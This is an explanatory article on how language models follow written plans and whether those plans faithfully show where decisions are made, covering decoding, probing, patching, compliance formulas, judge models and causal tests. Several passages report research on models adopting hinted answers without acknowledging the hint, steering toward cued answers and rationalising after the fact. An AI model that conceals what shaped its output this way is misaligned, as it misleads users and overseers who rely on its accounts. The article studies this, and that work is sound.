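# Plan adherence and plan faithfulness in language models

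## How a language model writes from a plan

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write an outline before the full text. *Plan adherence* is how closely the finished text matches the outline. *Plan faithfulness* is how accurately the outline reflects where and how the model made the choices that shaped the text.

A model asked for an essay on whether a town should close its main street to cars might first write a four-part outline, "trade, traffic, air, recommendation", and then an essay that covers those topics in that order. The essay adheres very closely to the outline. But the council mostly cares whether the essay comes out for or against closure, and an essay on either side would fit the same four headings. The verdict is a *consequential choice*, meaning one that changes what the text says or recommends and not just its wording. Finding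 where the model made this choice requires some knowledge of how language models produce text.

### Prompt, plan and text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the cycle that produces them. The model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

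p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the temperature, T, controls how far the probabilities spread out. A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. Greedy decoding always picks the top candidate, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities and so picks another token more than a third of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the top candidate's probability rises to 87 per cent, and at 2 it falls to 45 per cent.

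Most such draws matter little, such as whether the essay uses "shops" or "stores". But after "The council should", the tokens "close" and "keep" lead to opposite essays, and whichever one the model samples stays in the context for everything after it.

Write X for the prompt, P for the plan and Y for the main text. The model draws P from the distribution p(P | X) and then draws Y from p(Y | X, P), one token at a time:

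p(Y | X, P) = Π_t p(y_t | X, P, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Two features of this formula matter for outlines. First, P appears in it as ordinary text. A standard model has no separate component that stores the outline, checks the draft against it or blocks departures from it. Second, X stays in the formula. While the model writes Y, it can use *attention*, the operation by which the computation at one position takes in information from earlier positions, to draw on the prompt as easily as on the outline, so the text doesn't have to depend on the plan.

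In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) use the same three-part picture for a related case, in which a model fills in a checklist or a grading rubric before it gives a decision. They point out that the decision can agree with the checklist without depending on it, because the model may have reached the same result by a shortcut from the input. In their tasks, a fixed rule, such as adding up the points on a rubric, determines the correct decision from the checklist. Prose outlines have no such rule. The heading "recommendation" doesn't determine a verdict on the main street, so the model has to get the verdict from somewhere else.

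A designer could close the direct route from prompt to text by deleting the prompt once the plan is written. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did this with reasoning traces, the working a model writes before an answer, rather than with outlines. They deleted the question once the model had written its reasoning, so it had to answer from the reasoning alone. On a set of school mathematics problems, their trained model scored 57.1 per cent, against 63.3 per cent for a version that could still see the question. Deleting the prompt would do much more harm with an outline. From "trade, traffic, air, recommendation" alone, a model could not identify the subject as a street. Ordinary outlines contain too little information to write from on their own, so the prompt has to remain available.

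### What hidden states can and cannot hold

To turn input tokens into output scores, the model computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token at each layer. These vectors, called *hidden states*, do not appear in the text. Attention in these models covers only the current token and earlier ones, so the hidden states for the prompt depend only on the prompt, X, while those for the outline depend on X and the part of the outline, P, written so far.

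The prompt and plan tokens determine the model's hidden states. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) base their account of reasoning traces on this fact in *State over Tokens*, and it also applies to outlines. Only the tokens carry information from one generation cycle to the next. Software usually caches some intermediate results to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word.

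A model can have decided against closure before writing the outline only if it computed that verdict from the prompt, because its hidden states at that point are a function of X. Those states are the same every time the model reaches the end of the same prompt. If a hundred runs produce sixty essays for closure and forty against, the shared state may have contained a 60 to 40 lean, but it cannot have contained the decision, since it came before both kinds of essay. The verdicts differ because the decoder sampled different tokens afterwards. The same reasoning applies at the end of the outline. Two runs that share X and P start the essay in the same state, so if they reach opposite verdicts, the difference comes from tokens sampled during the essay.

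An author who privately makes up their mind, jots down a vague outline and remembers the decision while drafting is therefore a poor guide to how a language model writes. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had chat models host the word-guessing game, which requires the host to pick a secret word and stick to it. Partway through, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was some other word that fitted the same letters. Models that worked from the visible conversation alone failed to stick to one word, whatever their size. The prompt did not determine the word and nobody had written it down, so the models had no fixed word to recall. A verdict on the main street is different if the prompt determines it, because the model can then compute it again whenever it needs it.

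Some models reason at length before they reply. This reasoning also consists of tokens, so while it remains in the context, the hidden states depend on it as well as on X and P. Baldelli and colleagues note that standard chat interfaces discard this text between turns. If a user asks for an outline in one message and the essay in the next, the model can use conclusions from its discarded reasoning only as far as the outline records them.

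The outline may hold more information than a reader sees in its headings. The model conditions on the exact tokens, including their order, and Levy and colleagues stress that the tokens' effect on later computation need not match what a human reader takes them to mean. An outline that opens with "trade" might be followed by an essay against closure more often than one that opens with "air", though both look neutral.

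Rounding can make a model's output vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation users see at this setting to server load. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the last digits of the results. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect in three open models. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size left at least 99.9 per cent of the hidden vectors at the end of the prompt exactly the same in two of the models. With a coarser 16-bit format, common in practice, the vectors moved by roughly one per cent, in no consistent direction.

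Tiny differences of this kind can still change the text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they may change which token greedy decoding picks when the top two scores are close. In Khatri's 16-bit runs, the first generated token changed in 2.1 per cent of cases, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the paired runs were producing different tokens. An experimenter who wants to hold the outline fixed should therefore feed the model the same stored tokens rather than ask for the outline again and assume it will be the same.

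### Four research tools

Researchers have several ways to find out where a choice came from, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. For the main-street case, a researcher would collect many prompts about local disputes, record the hidden state at the last token of each, let the model write its essays, and train the classifier to predict the verdicts from the recorded states. Success on new prompts shows that information about the verdict is present before the outline begins, but not that the model uses it. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this as a limitation of probing. Also, because the hidden state is computed from the prompt, the probe may merely detect that the prompt mentions angry shopkeepers.

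To find out whether a hidden state affects a model's output, a researcher has to change it. In *activation patching*, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes it, the researcher runs the model on one input but replaces the hidden states at some layer with those from a run on a contrasting input. If the output shifts towards that of the contrasting run, the states at that layer contributed to the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise treating this as evidence of a causal contribution under one particular set-up, not as a full account of the model's algorithm, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats their advice.

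Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) warn in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that an effect measured by patching one place at a time, as most studies do, may change when another part of the network changes. They prove that, in an idealised network with simple linear connections, such patching can entirely miss some interactions between components. The problem may be small in practice. On one well-studied mechanism in GPT-2 small, an early model, the effect they tested changed by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run, though they call that result exploratory.

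*Steering* also intervenes on hidden states, but it adds a vector instead of swapping one in. A common method is to average the hidden states over prompts of one kind, subtract the average over prompts of another kind, and add the scaled difference while the model runs. If adding a vector made from "for" and "against" prompts to the hidden state at the end of the prompt reversed the essay's position, that would show that the state at that point can control the verdict. It would not show that the model normally relies on that state, because a large enough vector may change the output even where the model otherwise uses something else.

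*Resampling* requires no access to hidden states. The researcher keeps the text up to some point, has the model generate the rest many times, and counts the outcomes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed the method for reasoning traces in *Thought Branches*. They argue that a single sample is inadequate for causal claims because a model defines a distribution of continuations. In one set of experiments, they generated 100 continuations for each sentence they studied. With 100 samples and a near-even split, the standard error is about five percentage points, so small shifts are hard to detect.

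For outlines the useful points to resample from are the end of X and the end of P. The two are connected:

p(for | X) = Σ_P p(P | X) · p(for | X, P)

Suppose 60 out of 100 essays written from the prompt alone favour closure. If essays continued from the outline "trade, traffic, air, recommendation" also split about 60 to 40, the model left the verdict open until it wrote the essay. If 98 out of 100 favour closure, the verdict became fixed while the model wrote the outline, even though no heading states it. If the prompt alone already produces 98, the prompt fixed the verdict before the model wrote any outline.

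Resampling shows where in the text the odds shift, but not when the model computes the verdict. If 98 of 100 samples from a prompt give the same verdict, the hidden states might already encode it at the last prompt token, or the model might compute it only when it reaches the recommendation, with X still in its context. Distinguishing these possibilities requires probes and interventions on hidden states.

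### Explicit and implicit planning

"Planning" covers both what a model writes down and what it computes without writing it down. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two, using definitions based on a *goal token*, a later word that the model is working towards. In *forward planning*, the model forms a representation of the goal token's properties at an earlier position. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to generate the tokens in between. Planning is *explicit* if the representations are outputs of the model and *implicit* if they are part of its hidden activations. It is *successful* if the representations help cause the model to produce the goal token and the tokens in between make that token more likely.

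A short answer such as "an eye" illustrates the stages. If the hidden state at the end of the question encodes "eye", that is forward planning. If this encoding then causes the model to produce "an" instead of "a", that is backward planning, and both are implicit.

The outline P is an explicit plan. A *hidden plan* is implicit information about later text that the model holds in its hidden states and uses to produce that text. The main-street essay could have both. The hidden states at the end of the prompt might encode "against", which might lead the model to dwell on lost customers in the section on trade, even though the written outline has only the heading "recommendation". Maar and colleagues worked mainly with rhymes and one-word answers, where the goal is only a few words ahead. A result about rhymes does not by itself show that a model plans an essay's verdict hundreds of words in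 advance.

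## What it means for a text to follow its plan

Adherence is a relation between two texts, the outline and the finished piece. A reader who has both can assess it without knowing what the model's hidden states contained or even which text came first. The reader checks *coverage* (how much of the outline appears in the piece), *order* (whether the items appear in the planned sequence), and *absence of additions* (whether the piece contains only items from the outline).

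### A compliance score

*From Plan to Action* (2026), by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, gives formulas for all three. The paper studies programming agents, systems in which a language model reads, edits and tests code over many steps. The agents had a four-step plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They followed the plan to varying degrees, and more closely on the bugs they fixed. The formulas need only a list of planned items and a list of the items that occurred, so they also work for prose written from an outline.

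Let Φ be the set of planned items, m the number of items in it, and S the set of items found in the text. Then:

coverage = |Φ ∩ S| / m

order = LIS(i_1, …, i_m) / m

no additions = m / |Φ ∪ S|

compliance = (coverage × order × no additions)^(1/3)

Here i_k is the position where the k-th planned item first appears, if it does. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the largest number of planned items that first appear in the planned order. The last line is the geometric mean of the other three.

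The main-street outline lists trade (A), traffic (B), air (C) and the recommendation (D). Suppose the essay covers traffic, then trade, then parking (E), which is not in the outline, and ends with the recommendation, omitting air. Three of the four planned items appear, so coverage is 0.75. Trade first appears in position 2, traffic in position 1 and the recommendation in position 4. At most two of these are in the planned order (trade and the recommendation, for example), so order is 2/4, or 0.5. The outline and essay together contain five different items, four of them planned, so the score for no additions is 0.8. The product of the three scores is 0.3, and its cube root is about 0.67.

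Simpler departures from the same outline show how much each kind of fault costs:

| Items in the essay | Coverage | Order | No additions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, E, D | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| A, B, D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B, A, E, D | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

Omitting an item carries the largest penalty because it lowers both the coverage and order scores, each of which is divided by the full number of planned items. Length does not affect the scores. One sentence on air pollution would earn full credit for that item, and the detour into parking carries the same penalty whether it takes up a line or half the essay.

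The score also depends on how the text is divided into items. This is fairly easy for programming agents, since a program can recognise that an agent has edited a file or run a test. Liu and colleagues checked their automatic labels against those of two human annotators on 320 actions and found almost perfect agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99). Paragraphs are harder to classify. If a reader treats parking as part of traffic, the essay above contains no additions and its score rises from 0.67 to 0.72.

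Additions are a particular problem in prose, because a thousand-word essay written from a four-word outline consists almost entirely of material missing from the outline. The formula makes sense only at the level of topics or major events. Some writing systems allow for additions. The system in Wan and Chen's *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) works from a fixed chapter outline, but after each chapter it also records events that are not in the outline and may matter later in the plot.

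### Scores from judge models

For long texts, researchers usually do the matching with a *judge model*, a language model that reads the outline and the text and returns a score. In *LongEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 166 research papers, Wikipedia articles and blog posts written by people, and had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, summarise each section in four or five sentences. Ten models then wrote new versions using these summaries as plans. Qwen2.5-72B was also the judge, and scored how well each new section followed its plan. On research papers, the average scores ranged from 71 out of 100 for the smallest model to 88 for Qwen2.5-72B itself.

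The judge's instructions combine adherence and quality in one score, so a complete but dull section can score the same as a lively one that misses some planned points. A section that includes every planned point gets 5 out of 10 if it is somewhat redundant, 7 if it expresses the points reasonably well at an academic level, and 10 if it also shows deep and rigorous analysis. The scale has no step for a section that covers half of its points well.

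To test the judge, Wu and colleagues replaced some sections of the generated papers with sections from other generated texts. The average score fell from 88 with no replacements to 69 with half of the sections replaced and 52 with 90 per cent replaced. They take the fall as evidence that the judge works, and it does show that the judge can detect a mismatch. But if the remaining sections kept their average of 88, the replacements must have averaged about 48, although the judge's instructions were to give 2 out of 10 to text with little relevance to the plan. Some replacements may have fitted the plan by chance, since introductions to papers resemble one another, but a score of 50 does not mean that half of the plan made it into the text.

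Length had little effect on the judge's scores for following the plan. GPT-4o scored 87 when it wrote section by section and 82 when it wrote a whole paper at once from the same plans, even though writing at once produced only about a fifth of the requested length. Brief mentions received a lot of credit from the judge, as they did under the coverage formula.

Judge models also have biases unrelated to outlines. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) notes that several studies have found that judges prefer text they generated themselves, longer responses, and whichever response comes first in a comparison. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), judges favour their own model family even on fully objective criteria, and small changes in a rubric's wording can change the verdicts of safety judges. In *LongEval*, the judge's own model got the top score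 for following plans on research papers, one point ahead of GPT-4o. Self-preference could easily explain a gap that small.

Very long texts are also hard to judge. Wan and Chen had a judge list the contradictions in generated stories. The number of errors it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40 per cent as the stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and fell again by about as much between 50,000 and 100,000 words. They attribute this to the judge's inability to list every contradiction in so long a text, not to better writing. They therefore had it report only errors that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still checking them against the whole story. A judge of adherence would probably have similar trouble with a whole book. It is hard to predict whether its score would be too high because it missed unplanned additions, or too low because it missed planned points that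 the text covers.

Narrower questions make it easier to judge whether a text follows its plan. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that yes-or-no checklists raise agreement in scoring, though it warns that high agreement can hide differences in the scores themselves. For the main-street essay, a checklist might cover whether the text discusses the effect on shops and whether it recommends for or against closure. The answers could go straight into the coverage formula. Finding additions would take a separate pass, because a checklist drawn from the outline covers only what the outline contains. Plans written as entity chains or question-and-answer pairs are easier to check this way than loose headings.

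Many systems that plan before they write are evaluated mainly on the quality of the result. *STORYTELLER* (2025) describes a system whose text "adheres strictly" to a set of plot events, but its main comparison with other systems is on creativity, coherence, engagement, relevance to the prompt and overall quality. GPT-4o both writes the stories and judges them. In *Planning Beyond Text*, Gu, Guo and colleagues (2026) plan scripts as graphs of events and characters, then have GPT-4.1 compare the finished scripts in pairs. They run every method on three underlying models, partly to guard against self-preference. A high win rate is evidence that the whole procedure produces good stories, but a story could win even if it left out half of its planned events.

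### A model trained to write books from plans

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements of adherence in long fiction. They took about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and used language models to derive a plan from each one. The models split chapters into scenes and summarised each scene in short bullet points. They combined these into chapter summaries, and the chapter summaries into a description of the whole book, with its story arcs, characters, world rules and style. The models then wrote a prompt that a user might have typed to request such a book.

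The team then trained Ministral 3 14B Base, an open model from the French company Mistral, in the reverse direction, on sequences that gave the prompt first, then the plan, then the original human text. The plans were very detailed, making up 39 per cent of all the tokens in the collection, compared with 60 per cent for the books and 0.2 per cent for the prompts. Because a plan describes its book in far more detail than the prompt does, the model could predict the book's text better by using the plan, so training encouraged it to learn to do so.

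To generate a new book, the model writes a short preview, a plan for the book, a plan for the first chapter and then the first chapter. After that, it plans and writes the remaining chapters. Zierstek and colleagues tested the model on 360 prompts, 240 for original fiction and 120 for fan fiction, and scored how well each stage followed an earlier one. They used a scale from 1 to 7 and converted the scores to percentages, so that 1 became 0 per cent and 7 became 100 per cent.

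| Stages compared | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and preview | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| Preview and book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| Book plan and first chapter | 39.2% | 31.1% |

Zierstek and colleagues attribute the falling scores to a gradual loss of requested details. This probably explains part of the decline, but the last row is hard to interpret because a first chapter cannot cover the plan for an entire book. The first chapter scored much higher against its own chapter plan, at 73.1 per cent, or about 5.4 on the original scale.

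Later chapters followed their plans less closely. The score fell to 65.4 per cent for chapter 2 and then drifted downwards, ranging from 37.2 to 65.5 per cent across later chapters and ending at 50.8 per cent for the last one evaluated. This last figure corresponds to the middle of the seven-point scale and does not mean that half of the planned events occurred.

The team attributes the first drop to the order of writing, since the plan for chapter 1 comes directly from the book plan and the other chapter plans come from a later stage. They suggest that the slower decline occurs because the plan's influence weakens as the text gets longer. Distance alone is an unlikely cause, because the model plans and writes each later chapter in the same block. Competition from the growing amount of earlier prose is more plausible. The model also repeats itself endlessly when generations are long enough,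 which could lower the scores for late chapters even if the plan's influence did not gradually weaken.

To find out whether the model was using its plans, the team measured its attention to earlier tokens. In typical generations, about half of the attention from a chapter's tokens went to earlier parts of the sequence, such as the plans, and half stayed within the chapter. The early and late layers attended to the plans more than the middle layers did. In one first chapter, attention to the section on world rules rose sharply where the text turned to alliances and rivalries between factions, the kind of information that section contains. In later chapters, the earlier material also included finished prose, but the model still attended strongly to the plans.

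Zierstek and colleagues conclude that the plan remained active throughout and that the model did not ignore it. The attention patterns make it unlikely that the model ignored the plan entirely, but they do not show how much the text would have changed with a different plan, since a model can attend to a passage without it affecting the next word. In the study's results, attention to the plans persisted in later chapters even though adherence had dropped. One generation collapsed into repetition while the model still had access to its plans.

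Their other analysis used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a few active features in a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable pattern. This autoencoder had 82,944 features, with 64 active at each token. The team searched for features linked to recurring patterns in the generated books, then intervened on the candidates and measured the effect on the next word. They kept six patterns. The strongest was active in passages about danger and hard choices. Removing it lowered the score of a matching word relative to an alternative, such as "conflict" relative to "peace", by 0.85 on average, which more than halves the relative odds at a temperature of 1. The effect was in the expected direction in 79 per cent of 24 tests. For a feature connected with secrets and uncanny clues, the figure was 44 per cent.

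These interventions are better causal evidence than the attention patterns, but they show only that some features push the prose towards conflict or threat. A model could have such features even if it wrote no plan, and the tests did not measure whether the features help cause planned events to appear in the chapters.

### Vague plans

An outline with little detail is easy to follow. Essays for and against closing the main street can both score 1 against the four bare headings, because the headings don't include a verdict. If the outline had included "recommendation: keep the street open", the essay for closure would have missed a planned point and scored lower.

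Resampling from the prompt alone can show how much of a score comes from the plan being vague. Suppose a model writes 100 essays about the street with no outline, and 90 of them happen to cover the four topics in the usual order. A perfect score against an outline that lists those topics in that order is weak evidence that the outline shaped the essay, because most essays would have earned it without the outline. If only 5 of the 100 would have fitted a more detailed outline, a perfect score against that outline is much stronger evidence.

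Scores from different studies are hard to compare, partly because the plans differ in length relative to the texts. The plans in *LongEval* were between a fifth and a third as long as the original articles, while the plans for the Gutenberg books were about two-thirds as long as the books. A score of 88 in one study and 73 in the other therefore does not show that the first model followed plans better, even setting aside the different scales and judges.

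### Summaries made from a finished text

Suppose a model writes the main-street essay without an outline, and someone then asks it to list the essay's sections. The list will match the essay almost perfectly, even though it had no influence on the writing. If someone places the list above the essay, a reader cannot distinguish it from an outline written first. The compliance formulas cannot distinguish the two cases either, since their only inputs are the two lists of items.

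The Gutenberg collection contains thousands of such pairs. Each plan comes before its book in the training sequence and should fit it closely, but a model wrote the plan long after the novelist had finished the book. The plans in *LongEval* also came after the original articles. Models then wrote new versions from those plans, so the plans could have shaped the new versions.

Even a plan written first can match the text without affecting it. This can happen if the user's prompt already lists the four topics and the model takes them from the prompt both when it writes the plan and when it writes the text.

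Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, used backward outlines to compare seven writing systems. Each system outlined existing novels and other texts, and a judge scored the outlines. The criteria include coverage of the main plot points and "faithfulness", which here means adding no characters or events that are missing from the source. The systems' ranking on outlines correlated only moderately with their ranking on the texts they wrote, so skill at summarising a finished story may be a poor guide to skill at writing one from a plan. The evidence is thin, because the same model wrote and judged all the material and the comparison of written texts covered only a small subset of cases.

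## What it means for a plan to be faithful

Comparing an outline with the finished essay cannot show whether the outline is faithful, because a summary written afterwards can match the essay perfectly. Testing faithfulness requires comparing the outline with the process that produced the essay.

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from research on explaining the outputs of language-processing systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define the faithfulness of an explanation as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast this with *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find it. They illustrate the difference with an imagined system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is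 wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, because sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but the highlights don't show how the system reached any answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot test faithfulness by rating explanations. Likewise, a reader or a judge model cannot test whether an outline is faithful by rating it. "Trade, traffic, air, recommendation" is a sensible outline for an essay on the main street, but that is not evidence of where the model chose the verdict.

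They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some case where it goes wrong. Knowing how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input is more useful. For outlines, it makes sense to judge faithfulness separately for each choice in the essay. An outline may correctly explain the essay's verdict but give a false reason for why the essay spends so long on parking.

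### Other uses of the word

Several papers on planning use "faithful" in a different sense, to mean that the content of an outline or specification matches another text. Song applied the word to how well outlines match existing novels. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) applies it to models that translate a task from ordinary language into a formal specification, which a planning program then solves. A model can make a specification solvable by weakening the goal or dropping a constraint, so the paper checks the goals, objects and rules for actions against the original task. An outline could be faithful in this sense whatever process led to the essay.

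In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) use "plan-order faithfulness" to mean that an agent executes the steps of its plan in the declared order. When agents received their plan only as text, they completed all the checkable steps in order in 12 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Plan-order faithfulness is a measure of adherence, since it compares a plan with a record of what the agent did.

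*Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) uses a definition closer to the process. It calls a model's preliminary analysis of a mathematics problem faithful if the model actually uses it, and tests this by substituting other analyses. This definition covers only part of what people usually mean by "faithful".

### Dependence, place of decision and completeness

Suppose an outline for the main-street essay ends with "recommendation: keep the street open", and the essay argues for exactly that. Someone who calls this outline faithful could be making any of three claims:

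- the verdict depends on the outline, so a different outline would have led to a different verdict;
- the model made the choice in the outline and not before it;
- the outline leaves out no consequential choice.

Most research on these questions concerns reasoning traces, which differ from outlines because a trace usually leads to a short answer that is either right or wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple test of whether an answer depends on a step. If replacing the step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step is irrelevant.

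*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a correct answer depends on each step of the trace that led to it. A step's *probability of necessity* is the chance that the answer would have been wrong if that step had been different and the model had regenerated everything after it. The paper estimates a related score by generating many continuations. In one setting, removing low-scoring steps cut the average solution to a school mathematics problem from 114 tokens to 27, with no loss of accuracy. An essay may likewise depend heavily on one line of its outline and not at all on the next. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that tests that treat a trace as a single unit do not show which parts of it matter more than others.

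Whether a model makes its decision in the plan is a separate question from whether its output depends on the plan. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term *pre-committed answer* for one that the model has determined before it writes any reasoning. Barez and colleagues treat after-the-fact rationalisation as a failure of dependence. But a model can decide on a verdict before it writes an outline, and the verdict in its essay can still depend on that outline.

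An outline is most obviously incomplete when it has only the heading "recommendation". It can also be incomplete when it contains the verdict but omits what led to it. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. If a model sides with the user because the prompt mentions that they own a shop on the main street, an outline that lists only lost trade omits the consequential choice to side with the user.

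How much an outline has to disclose is debatable. Barez and colleagues expect a trace to state the causally important factors, but not every internal computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint can shape the reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. The paper tests this with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of the hint's effect passes through the trace. This is a good reason to think that the answer depends on such traces, but it doesn't show that they are complete. A reader of the outline would still not learn that the user's shop affected the verdict.

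Barez and colleagues also want reasoning to be sound, though they concede that a faithful trace may record a model's mistakes. For outlines, soundness is best left out of the definition, because an outline that accurately records an essay's poor argument is still faithful.

A result in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) suggests that dependence and completeness do not always go together in practice. On questions where adding a hint changed the model's answer, judge models classified Qwen3-8B as acknowledging the hint's influence in 89 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54 per cent. Yet blocking the answer's access to the reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's output less than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. Jia and colleagues conclude that this way of measuring dependence is unreliable. They may well be right, but a model that discloses a cause more often need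 not rely more on the text that discloses it.

### Correct reports of earlier choices

If a user asks for an essay against closure, the prompt determines the essay's conclusion and the outline only repeats it. People who study explanations disagree about whether an outline counts as faithful when it correctly reports a conclusion that it did not determine.

One argument in favour is that an explanation can be true without being part of what it explains. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) allows an explanation to be faithful even if the model gives it after its prediction. In the paper's example, Llama2 rejects a job candidate based on a CV. When asked for a small edit that would change its answer, the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers then submit the edited CV in a new session, where the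 model cannot see its earlier explanation. The model accepts the candidate, so they count the explanation as faithful.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in reasoning traces. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and tracked the model's confidence in its final answer as the reasoning progressed. When QwQ-32B acknowledged that a cue had influenced it, its confidence was typically high from the start and stayed high, so the reasoning seems to have reported the cue's influence without adding to it. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they found reasoning that steered the model towards the suggested answer without acknowledging the cue.

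Sceptics can point out that an editor who wants a different verdict will change the outline, which will have no effect if the model takes the verdict straight from the prompt. Such an outline could also be inaccurate, because it agrees with the essay only as long as the model interprets the prompt the same way both times. Results from Madsen and colleagues give this worry some support, because the most faithful type of explanation varied by model. On film reviews, it was rewriting the text for Llama2, listing the important words for Mistral, and blacking them out for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues also note that a model could pass their test without any insight into its own workings if it imitated people well enough at both classifying and explaining.

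Much of the disagreement goes away if one looks at the exact wording of the outline. "Recommendation: keep the street open" records the verdict without implying when the model settled it, so it is true as a report. "Weigh trade against air quality, then decide" implies that the verdict is still open, so it gives a false account of how the essay came about if the prompt had already settled the verdict. An outline that correctly reports an earlier choice is faithful about what the model chose, even though the model made the choice before writing the outline. The report's accuracy alone does not show that changing it would change the essay.

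### Four causal structures

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes these possibilities with causal graphs that connect an instruction, a reasoning trace and an answer. An arrow from one item to another means that changing the first changes the second. The table restates the graphs for a prompt (X), a plan (P) and the essay's verdict (Y).

| Structure | Arrows | Meaning for an outline |
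|---|---|---|
| Chain | X → P → Y | The prompt affects the verdict only through the outline |
| Common cause | X → P, X → Y | The prompt affects both, and changing the outline does not change the verdict |
| Full connection | X → P, P → Y, X → Y | The verdict depends on both the outline and the prompt |
| Isolation | none to Y | The verdict depends on neither |

The arrows to Y show effects on the essay's verdict only, since an essay always takes its subject from the prompt. Bao and colleagues describe a model with a chain as reasoning and a model with a common cause as explaining, because the second writes reasoning to fit an answer it was already likely to give.

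To identify the structure, they changed the trace while keeping the instruction fixed, then did the reverse. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 74 to 2 per cent when they replaced numbers in the reasoning with random digits, but did not fall when the instruction included a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, so they classed this as a chain. On long additions, its accuracy fell only from 78 to 76 per cent when they corrupted the reasoning, but from 78 to 23 per cent when they added the misleading sentence, which indicates a common cause. Across four models and six tasks, they found four chains, five common causes, ten full connections and five cases of isolation.

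*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, added models trained to reason at length before they reply. These models had chains in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary models, and common causes in 3 per cent, compared with 20 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, each had a chain on five of six tasks. Models that had only learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a chain on three of the six.

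A chain does not guarantee faithful reasoning, although both papers associate the two. Bao and colleagues keep the trace fixed when they add the misleading sentence, so their test misses cases where the sentence would have changed the trace and, through it, the answer. For example, a user's shop could bias the outline against closure without being mentioned, and the result would still count as a chain.

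The classification also depends on sample size. With the model's own reasoning held fixed, a drop of 1.7 percentage points after the misleading sentence was statistically significant on a logic test with 600 questions, but a larger drop of 2.5 points was not significant on another test with 204 questions.

A more basic limitation is that all these tasks have correct answers. The sum of two numbers is fixed before the model writes anything, so a chain shows that the model gets its answer from the reasoning, but not that it decides anything there. Bao and colleagues also ran their models at temperature zero, so sampling played no part. But an essay on the main street has no correct verdict, and sampling can determine which one the model reaches.

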